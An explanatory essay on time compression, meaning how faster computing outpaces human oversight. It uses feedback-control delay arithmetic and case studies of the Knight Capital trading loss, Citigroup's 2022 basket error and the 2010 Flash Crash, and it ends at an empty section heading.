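# Time compression: how faster computing and automated processes outpace human tracking, control and governance

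## What time compression is and how delay becomes loss of control

Time compression occurs when a process becomes faster relative to the human activities around it. It usually happens because a computer has taken over work that people did, or a faster computer has replaced a slower one. The people who watch the process, correct it and make rules for it still work at their old pace.

The main analysis of time compression is Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), written while he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. Sandberg starts by observing that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. "Speeding up" therefore means either that more events of one kind occur for every event of another kind, or that an event now happens before something it used to follow. The change of order is more serious for control.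 For example, the job of an engineer on duty depends on reading an alert before a program finishes doing damage, and a fast enough program reverses that order.

Scholars disagree about whether history as a whole is accelerating. Sandberg leaves that question open and limits his claims to computation and other automated processes. His conceptual paper reviews the physics and then reasons from examples. It does not count failures, so its categories are trustworthy only as far as they classify real cases well.

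### How much faster computing can get

A processor computes by switching physical parts from one state to another, so its speed is limited by how fast those parts can switch. Semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, a millionth of a millionth of a second. Chemistry sets the limit for ordinary matter, because above roughly 10¹⁵ switches a second, the energy involved exceeds the energy of the bonds between atoms and the device starts to break up. Sandberg estimates that the computers of 2018 switched about 100,000 times more slowly than that. He also cites a far higher limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Matter in that state would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so the chemical limit is the useful one.

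Better algorithms add to the gains from hardware. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. For N data points, the older method took a number of steps proportional to N², while the fast one takes a number proportional to N log N. For a million points, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, or about 50,000 times fewer on the same machine. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which Sandberg cites, found that gains from algorithms have often been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Nobody can schedule progress in algorithms, because predicting an insight is often as hard as having it. Steps that must wait for one another also limit how much a whole task speeds up.

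Sandberg's forecast from past trends is weaker evidence. Even when he fits S-shaped curves, which must eventually flatten, to the history of computing power, the median forecast is about 20 further orders of magnitude, with a 95 per cent probability of at least a factor of 100,000. But he measures computing power in operations per second per dollar, which rises when computers get cheaper as well as when they get faster. It is also hard to tell where a curve will level off while it is still rising steeply.

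Communication has less room to speed up than computation, because signals already travel close to the speed of light. Optical fibres carry them at about 70 per cent of it. At that rate a message takes about 95 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, during which a three-gigahertz processor runs through nearly 300 million cycles. A faster chip would complete more cycles in that time, but the message would take just as long. Sensors and machinery also limit speed. A sensor that samples more often collects less light in each sample, until noise obscures the signal, and large valves and motors respond slowly however quickly the command arrives. Time compression therefore affects small, self-contained computations much more than systems that span continents or move heavy objects.

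Human speed barely changes. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* announced a programming model that delivers more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised hardware. A token is a fragment of text, usually estimated at about three quarters of an English word, so the model can produce some 45,000 words a minute. That is about 190 times reading speed, so a person would need more than three hours to read one minute of output. The comparison is rough, because the speed is OpenAI's own figure for one of its smaller models and people do not read code the way they read non-fiction. But even a reviewer who read only one word in ten would need about 19 minutes for each minute of output.

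### What a late correction costs

A difference in speed is harmless by itself but becomes dangerous when someone has to correct the faster process. Feedback control theory explains how this happens.

Feedback control means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a helmsman does it with a boat's heading. In his Lund University lecture slides, *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) writes that feedback can weaken disturbances, stabilise unstable machines and make good systems out of bad components. He adds that it can cause instability and that it feeds measurement errors into the system.

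Every controller has a response delay, the time from an event to the moment a correction takes effect. Where people are in charge, the delay includes noticing that something is wrong, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. Call this time T. Call the time in which a growing disturbance becomes twice as large its doubling time, D. By the moment the correction takes effect, the disturbance has grown by a factor of

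2^(T/D).

A disturbance that doubles every 10 minutes doubles six times during a one-hour response delay, growing to 64 times its original size. If the delay is half an hour, it grows to 8 times its original size. If the delay is still an hour but the disturbance doubles every five minutes, it grows to 4,096 times its original size.

The growth depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time, which is Sandberg's point about relative speed in algebraic form. A team that needs six days to deal with a problem that doubles daily faces the same 64-fold growth as the team that needs an hour to deal with one that doubles every ten minutes.

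Computers affect D as well as T. Sandberg notes that when growth feeds on itself, the strength of the feedback relative to friction and delays determines how fast a disturbance grows. By friction he means the effort of acting and reacting, such as making a phone call, filling in a paper form or walking across the trading floor. Engineers usually want some friction, because a system with too little is hard to control. Fast computers and links remove friction, so D falls, but T does not change if it consists mostly of people reading, thinking and meeting.

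The formula assumes steady exponential growth, but real disturbances eventually stop growing. A computer worm runs out of machines to infect, and a trading loss stops growing when the firm runs out of money. The formula describes the early stage, when a correction does the most good. It doesn't apply to harm that happens all at once.

### Why correcting harder does not help

The obvious answer to a disturbance 64 times its first size is a correction 64 times as strong. To see why this fails, put the correction into an equation. Let x be the distance of the system from its target. Left alone, x grows at a rate a, where a = ln 2/D, or about 0.069 a minute for a doubling time of 10 minutes. The controller pushes back with strength k, in proportion to the value of x that held one response delay ago:

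dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T).

Without a delay the equation reduces to dx/dt = (a − k)·x, and any k larger than a makes the disturbance shrink.

Now suppose the delay is an hour and the disturbance starts at size 1. When the first correction takes effect, x has reached 64, but the correction is based on the measurement from an hour earlier, when x was 1. To halt the growth at that moment, k must be 64 times a. A controller that strong halts the growth and brings x down to zero 14.4 minutes later. But corrections based on the measurements taken while x was rising to 64 are still arriving, and nothing in the rule cancels them. Two hours after the start, the system is nearly 13,000 units off target in the opposite direction, compared with 4,096 units off if nobody had done anything.

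A weaker push does not rescue the controller either, and a rough derivation shows why. If x changes little during one delay, then x(t − T) is approximately x(t) − T·dx/dt. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1 − kT)·dx/dt = (a − k)·x.

The disturbance shrinks only if k exceeds a, so that the correction outpaces the growth. The product kT must also stay below 1, or the correction overshoots. Both conditions can hold only if aT is less than 1.

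Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove the exact version. For every k greater than a, the equation is stable up to a delay of arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²) and unstable beyond it. That limit falls as k rises, and it is always shorter than 1/a. Since 1/a equals D/ln 2, the response delay must be less than about 1.44 doubling times, whatever the strength of the correction. With a doubling time of 10 minutes, the formula gives these limits:

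| Correction strength k, as a multiple of a | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13.5 minutes |
| 1.5 | 10.9 minutes |
| 2 | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 | 4.0 minutes |
| 10 | 2.1 minutes |

The absolute limit of 14.4 minutes has little practical use, because a controller can approach it only when k is so close to a that recovery takes almost forever. Stronger correction speeds up recovery but requires a faster response. Just past the limit, the system swings from side to side, farther each time, like a boat whose helmsman keeps reacting to a heading it has already left. Åström designs controllers to a stricter rule, keeping the product of growth rate and delay below 0.33. For the ten-minute disturbance, this means responding within 4.8 minutes.

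### Prediction and preparation

The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to a controller that reacts only to an old measurement. A controller that keeps a record of its own commands can do better. In the worked example, an operator who remembered how much correction was already on its way would have stopped adding to it.

Kunisch and Rodrigues apply this idea in a controller that acts on a forecast of the system's state when the command takes effect. For the simple equation above, the controller computes the forecast by multiplying the current estimate of x by 2^(T/D), to allow for growth during the delay, and subtracting what the corrections already on their way will have removed by then. If the forecast is accurate, the controller behaves as though there were no delay, and the limit disappears.

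However, forecasts are never perfectly accurate, and the growth that makes the delay dangerous also magnifies their errors. If the estimate of the present disturbance is off by 1 unit, the forecast an hour ahead is off by 64. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that any linear controller amplifies the worst measurement errors by at least e^(aT), which equals 2^(T/D). Prediction makes an otherwise impossible problem solvable, but only with very accurate measurements and a very accurate model, and the accuracy required doubles with each doubling time added to the delay.

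Leong and Doyle use the example of balancing a stick on the palm, which anyone can try with an extendable pointer. A short stick falls faster than a long one. They assume a human response delay of 0.3 seconds, most of it due to vision. Their formula then gives a minimum error amplification of about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre, and about 6.5 for one of 25 centimetres. The short stick is therefore much harder to balance, although people tend to expect the opposite.

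The forecasting controller must also know how long the delay will be. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) studies the case where it does not, so one controller has to cope with every delay from zero up to some maximum. The paper proves that, for a system with this kind of runaway growth, the maximum is finite for any linear controller with fixed settings. Earlier results it cites show that a controller whose settings vary over time can in theory tolerate any delay. Institutions usually face unknown delays. An emergency committee, for example, seldom knows beforehand whether it will need twenty minutes or three hours.

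People rely on prediction when their senses are too slow. Top table-tennis players complete a forehand topspin stroke in under 200 milliseconds, while the delay from human vision to arm movement is about 160 milliseconds, according to figures collected in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* (2025). That leaves almost no time to steer the stroke by sight, so the player has to predict where the ball will be and commit to the stroke.

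Another remedy is a pre-planned response, an action decided before the event so that it can be taken without deliberation. This removes from T most of the time for understanding and deciding. Sandberg calls such actions "cached" and thinks they matter most where events leave some time to act but too little for careful thought. However, somebody must have foreseen the event. For example, a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, will catch the events its designers described but may miss any others.

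Preparation also cannot remove the time that evidence takes to arrive. A controller has to be certain enough that the triggering condition has occurred, and a faster processor does not make the evidence arrive sooner. Sandberg suggests that the real limit on decision speed may be how much uncertainty the people responsible will accept. Deciding sooner than that saves time but increases the risk of being wrong.

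### Three ways to lose control, and two gaps

The equation describes one controller and one growing quantity. Sandberg gives a broader account of how speed leads to loss of control, in which he distinguishes three failures.

Direct loss of control occurs when the controller cannot track the system's state or decide what to do fast enough. His historical example is an empire whose army reaches a rebellious province only after the rebels have dug in. In terms of the delay arithmetic, the capital takes longer to respond than the rebellion takes to become too strong to put down. Empires coped by giving local governors the power to act, which shortened the delay but created a risk that the governors would rebel.

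In a systemic failure, each part works as designed but the whole behaves badly. One example, which Sandberg mentions in another context, is the jump in oil prices in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier. It made sense for each trader to act on the news before checking it, because checking took too long. Once the price had moved, it no longer made sense to act on the true information alone either. The runaway growth came from the way traders reacted to one another, not from any single trader's growth rate or response delay, so a supervisor who watched each trader separately would have found nothing to correct.

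The third failure is asynchrony, in which parts that run at different speeds, or on information of different ages, fail to coordinate. If two branches of a bank each check a balance that is a few seconds old, both can pay out the same last hundred pounds. The assumption of a single delay T does not hold here. Leong and Doyle acknowledge this limitation of their own model, noting that large systems consist of many modules with different delays and that few theories deal with that at all. Asynchrony can also get worse when only some parts get faster. If the branches process withdrawals ten times as quickly over the same telephone line, they can make more withdrawals before the balances agree.

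The categories overlap. A mismatch between old and new data can start a disturbance, which then spreads as parts that each work correctly interact, until it develops faster than the people in charge can respond. Distinguishing the categories is still useful because they need different remedies. A faster supervisor helps with direct loss of control but may do little about a systemic failure, which requires changing how the parts interact.

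Sandberg also names two differences in speed behind these failures. The cybernetic gap is between a computation and whatever controls it, and the ethical gap is between computation and the human world that sets its goals. Surveillance, which he also discusses, can illustrate both. There would be a cybernetic gap if officers could search for a person in seconds but inspectors audited the searches only once a year. If real-time searches were possible before legislators had settled whether anyone should be able to make them, that would be an ethical gap.

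Closing the first gap does not close the second. Even if software checked every search against the rules as it happened, the rules might still date from a time when finding someone took weeks of paperwork. Sandberg expects this to produce more and more situations in which people must act and no policy exists, because understanding a new situation and deciding what should be done about it happen at human speed.

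One objection is that slow institutions have always governed fast activity. A constitution changes over decades, statutes over years and official policies over months, and each layer sets limits for the quicker one below it. Sandberg agrees that this arrangement works and that organisations need fast subsystems close to day-to-day operations. He thinks control fails when people at one layer no longer understand what is happening at the next. He suspects, without arguing it at length, that this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial instruments or their implications.

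Governments can speed up the parts of their work that consist of processing information or applying well-defined rules. Sandberg worries that officials will come to prefer whatever software can do quickly over slower procedures that need judgement, and that the public will get opaque decisions with little legitimacy. Alternatively, a regulator can slow the process down with an imposed delay, a rule that makes a fast process wait. This lengthens D, whereas speeding up the regulator would shorten T. The two are interchangeable in the formula but quite different politically, because an imposed delay takes something away from whoever profits from being fast.

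### When the controller becomes fast enough

Conversely, if the response delay falls far enough below the doubling time, a system that nobody could hold steady becomes manageable, often suddenly. Sandberg calls this a "cybernetic feedback shift".

An airbag has to begin inflating before the driver has moved far towards the steering wheel. Its control unit reads its sensors and decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, a small fraction of the time a person needs to react. Dedicated electronics could do this by the early 1970s, and faster electronics since then have mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Safety depended on meeting the deadline, and the same computation at half the required speed would have been useless because the airbag would have fired too late.

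Japan's earthquake early warning system also depends on responding faster than the hazard spreads. Seismic waves travel at a few kilometres a second and electronic signals travel tens of thousands of times faster, so detectors near the source can send a command to stop trains before the shaking reaches them. The system became possible once detection, transmission and reaction together took less time than the wave took to arrive. Its whole benefit comes from reversing the order of two events, so that the train brakes before the ground beneath it moves.

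Åström's design rule gives the shortest stick that a controller with a given delay can comfortably balance. For a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds, that is about half a metre. For a machine using a camera that takes 50 pictures a second, a delay of 0.02 seconds, it is only four centimetres. The length depends on the square of the delay, so a controller three and a half times as fast can handle a stick about one-twelfth as long. The rule is conservative, since with the 0.3 seconds that Leong and Doyle assume for a person, it would require a stick nine metres long, and people manage with much less.

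Every improvement in electronics has widened the safety margin for airbags and train brakes, because a car crash takes as long now as it did in 1970 and seismic waves have not sped up. Many other controllers lack this advantage. In a market or a computer network, the process under control runs on the same kind of hardware as its controller, so it gets faster too. If both speed up equally, the ratio of T to D stays the same. If part of the response still passes through a person, the ratio gets worse with each new generation of machines. Sandberg warns that a system that can no longer keep track of what it regulates "can suddenly become worse than useless".

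## Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unintended trading in 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a stockbroker based in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million because one of its computers kept buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The incident is the clearest case of direct loss of control. Senior staff saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, but took about 45 minutes to stop the trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated, and its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the most detailed account. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

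Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to the exchanges as one or more "child" orders. In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The programmers reused an on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

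Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If the old function were switched on again, it would not stop when the parent order was filled.

From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. One technician missed a server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

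The eighth server's error turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

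Knight's $460 million loss averages a little over $10 million for each of the 45 minutes of response delay. Only an average is available, because Knight realised the loss on the positions it had built up and the SEC reports only totals. Those positions grew by about $148 million a minute, through some 1,500 trades a second. A program stuck in a loop adds damage at a roughly steady rate, so the loss here grew more nearly in proportion to the delay T than exponentially, as 2^(T/D). The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) recounts that even this slower kind of growth pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

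### Where the time went

Knight's first chance to act came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Someone who read the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the opening. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, nobody had the job of reading them, and staff did not use them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

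When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that the systems could not match to a customer's order. They saw it on PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which relied entirely on people watching it. PMON raised no alarms and did not display the account's limit, so staff had to know the limit already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate and lengthened the response delay as the unintended trading sped up.

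The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, Knight's positions would have passed the limit in less than a second. Because the account collected positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where that morning's positions were coming from.

They also had no written incident procedure or guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading, although disconnecting it would not have required a diagnosis. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, since undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step. This exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too, and further customer orders set it off. Unlike the late corrections in the feedback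 equation, this repair did harm because it relied on a wrong diagnosis, made in a hurry with $10 million a minute at stake.

### Bad engineering or speed?

Much of this is ordinary carelessness, and the SEC's findings give some support to the objection that speed had little to do with it. At any trading speed, double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter.

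The carelessness explains why the error occurred, but not the size of the loss. Suppose a clerk had lost his tally and kept repeating orders that he had already filled, at one trade a minute. After 45 minutes he would have made 45 unwanted trades, which a colleague could have sorted out the same morning. The SEC similarly writes that, without appropriate controls, speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". This is a regulator's judgement in a settlement, and the SEC did not test it.

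In October 2011, after a weekend disaster drill, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data and generated price quotes from it on Monday morning. That was also bad engineering, and it cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. At the average rate of its losses in August 2012, Knight lost that much in about 45 seconds. If someone had disconnected SMARS after one minute, the loss would have been about $10 million, which the firm could have absorbed.

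The objection is partly right, since nothing forced Knight to respond at human speed. It already had software that automatically stopped trading in certain strategies of one trading group when results passed a set limit. After the October error, it could have asked whether its other systems needed something similar. Instead, it changed the system that had failed and added a line to a checklist.

### Limits that act before the trade

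The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule that Knight later broke, Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Brokers had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011. The rule requires a broker to limit its own total exposure and each customer's, and to automatically reject any order that would exceed those limits. The broker must also reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. These checks must happen before an order reaches an exchange.

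The SEC justified pre-trade limits with the example of a faulty program that placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to detect the fault, the program would by then have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A pre-trade limit is set in advance, so it removes nearly all of that delay.

One respondent to the consultation wanted brokers to measure exposure by completed trades, which would have blocked further orders only after a breach. The SEC refused because exposure can build up very quickly while orders are still waiting. It did allow brokers to discount waiting orders according to how likely they were to execute, because some trading strategies cancel most of their orders.

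Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, but the duplicates arose inside SMARS, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened, for the opening auction. A firm-wide exposure limit, enforced at the last step before orders reached the market, would have stopped the trading even if no one understood Power Peg.

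Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year by then. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, but they did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The rule leaves room for this kind of mistake because it requires "reasonably designed" controls and lets each firm set its own thresholds. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the firm lost, on average, every 70 seconds that morning.

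### Kill switches

A pre-trade limit rejects individual orders, while a kill switch stops a whole running system. The switch therefore works even when every order looks acceptable, but a person or program first has to conclude that the system has gone wrong. If a person has to make that judgment, most of the response delay remains.

Two months after the failure, a group of exchanges, brokers and investment firms proposed an automatic version for exchanges (Industry Working Group, 2012). They wrote that the existing halts, triggered by sharp price moves, did not stop the trading before it had done significant harm, and that the rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades did not allow the exchanges to reverse it. The group said this was because prices had not moved much, which fits poorly with the SEC's later figures for the 37 stocks.

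Under the proposal, each exchange would add up the size of a firm's net positions in all stocks, counting long and short positions alike. A firm with a $600 long position in one stock and a $400 short position in another would have an exposure of $1,000. The exchange would alert the firm as it approached an agreed limit, which the firm could raise if it had a good reason. If the firm broke the limit, the exchange would stop its trading until an authorised person at the firm confirmed by voice that it could resume. The group reported that, on preliminary data, the mechanism would have helped in recent events. But each exchange would count only its own trades, so a large error could be spread over several exchanges before any of them acted. For that reason, the group suggested studying a central control at the clearing agencies.

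Brokers worried more about a kill switch being triggered by mistake. At an SEC meeting in October 2012, summarised in *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, participants asked for several layers of thresholds and for time to explain before a shutdown. The request is understandable because cutting off a large broker strands its customers, but at the rate Knight was losing money, a ten-minute explanation would have cost about $100 million. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* takes its title from a remark at the meeting by Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, who called the mechanism layered and complex.

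Exchanges in America and Europe were beginning to install kill switches by December 2012, according to Flanagan (2012) in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*. American exchanges took longer to agree on a common design. Global Custodian's *Exchanges Address SEC Concerns on Technology Glitches* describes them as still working towards a consensus under Mary Jo White, who became chair of the SEC in 2013.

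### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Ten years later, a larger typing error tested the controls firms had built. On 2 May 2022, a London trader at Citigroup wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit cost more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) follows the order through the bank's systems almost minute by minute.

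The trader did check the total. But a price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price, and the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right. At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft ones with a click, then clicked "OK" on a confirmation that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion. The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

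| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | $163 billion |
| They remained open until the trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |
| They were sold on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

As the sales went through, a broad European share index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. Two teams should have caught the error. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts. The other used a monitor that had filtered out most of the warnings, and sent an email 20 minutes after the trading had ended. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the bank's exposure was moving the wrong way, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts.

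Citigroup lost $48 million in 14 minutes, or about $3.5 million a minute, roughly a third of Knight's rate. Part of the difference came from the algorithm the trader had chosen, which spread its sales over the whole day and left time for someone to notice. The automatic limits also did far more than the warnings, although the table overstates their effect, since nobody could have sold $444 billion of shares in a day.

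One more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since May 2013, and the London desk got one eleven days after the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million in its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and Germany's regulator fined it nearly €13 million, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The British fines alone exceeded the trading loss, unlike Knight's penalty.

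Enforcement cases cannot show how often pre-trade limits work, because a blocked order seldom becomes a case. Inspections give a wider view, and they suggest that the weak point is how firms set and maintain the limits. *Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 report by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms with missing or unreasonable thresholds and firms that do not make sure temporary increases are reversed. The 2024 edition lists much the same failings. Citigroup had a similar problem with a control that suspended an order when the share price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the setting until after the error in May 2022.

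## The 2010 Flash Crash and automatic trading halts

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent and recovered almost completely within about half an hour. The crash was a systemic failure in Sandberg's sense because it resulted from the way many people and correctly functioning programs reacted to one another, unlike Knight Capital's losses two years later, which came from one firm's faulty program. Exchanges responded by adding circuit breakers, with mixed results.

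### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. They hold each position briefly, make small profits on many trades and try to end the day owning almost nothing. Speed matters to them because the first to react to new information gets the best price. They are also useful to other traders because, when a seller arrives before a buyer, they can buy from the seller and sell to the buyer a moment later. The specialists who used to do this on stock exchange floors had a duty to keep trading, but most high-frequency traders have no such duty.

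In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) studied the records of every account that traded the E-mini on 6 May. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, worth about $55,000 at the time. Traders use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded in very large volumes while keeping their holdings close to a target. The 16 accounts traded more than 1.45 million contracts that day, almost a third of the total, but rarely held more than 3,000 at once.

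### Thirteen minutes in May

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They published it on 30 September 2010, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The later version of *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quotes the report's central passages.

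At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had once spent more than five hours selling 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. This time it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, more than ten times as fast.

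High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They also traded contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. These trades added to trading volume, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose.

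A simple model gives an idea of how strong this loop could be. Let B be the market's other trading each minute, s the number of contracts the program sells, and m the number of times each of those contracts changes hands within the minute. The program's next sale is then

0.09 × (B + m·s).

The program's sales settle at about 10 per cent of B if each contract changes hands once, 16 per cent if it changes hands five times, and 90 per cent if it changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, sales grow every minute until the order runs out. Neither the model nor the program takes account of price, but real buyers do, and by 2:45 most of them had withdrawn. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

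The price then fell faster than at any other point in the afternoon, as the records used by Kirilenko and colleagues show:

| New York time | E-mini price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00 | The price has fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | Trading pauses |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
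| 2:45:38 | | A sustained rise begins |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

The pause came from a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. The breaker stops trading for five seconds whenever the next trade would move the price by more than six index points, and this one would have moved it by 6.5. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price.

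The pause applied only to the futures market in Chicago, so trading in individual shares continued and some prices kept falling. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. These orders reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Most securities were back to normal by 3:08.

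Some traders were also working from old prices. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that Nanex, a market data firm, found delays in the system that distributes quotes from the New York Stock Exchange. Because of this asynchrony, two traders could see different prices for the same share at the same moment. Such delays also occur on quieter days. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of trading on an otherwise typical afternoon. Trades from different exchanges entered the market-wide record after different delays, and several successive trades appeared in it at once.

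### What caused it?

Almost every part of the market worked as designed. The fund's program sold 9 per cent of trading volume, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the stop-loss orders triggered sales when prices fell.

The fund's program is the easiest to criticise because it ignored price on a day when traders were nervous. Tying sales to volume was sensible, since high volume usually means that many people want to buy, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth, so volume no longer measured demand.

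Nanex disputed the regulators' view that this sale set off the crash. It argued that the program did not push the price down, because it only offered contracts at the going price and waited for buyers, and that most of its sales came after the market had reached its lowest point. The first claim is doubtful because a 2016 study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. The second claim fits the regulators' figures, which show that 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. However, the 35,000 already sold were more than ten times what the high-frequency traders were normally willing to hold.

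The role of those traders is also in dispute. In 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, because after buying for several minutes they started selling and competed with the fund for the few remaining buyers. The later version of the paper emphasises a narrower finding, that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before, while for slower market makers it changed. The two findings are compatible, because behaviour that does no harm on an ordinary day can add to a fall when buyers are scarce.

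The 2011 figures also show that the price recovered because buyers returned, even though selling continued. During the 13-minute fall, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. During the 23-minute rebound, the sellers sold more than 110,000 further contracts, but the buyers bought as many. The five-second pause probably helped by giving buyers time to place orders, but a single event cannot show whether they would have returned without it.

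In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with 22 counts of fraud and market manipulation, according to Encyclopedia.pub. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Shortly before the crash, he had placed such orders for thousands of E-mini contracts. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. His orders may well have made a fragile market worse, but the plea does not establish that he caused the crash, and prosecutors accused him of using the same methods over several years, mostly without a crash.

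### Price jumps too fast for people

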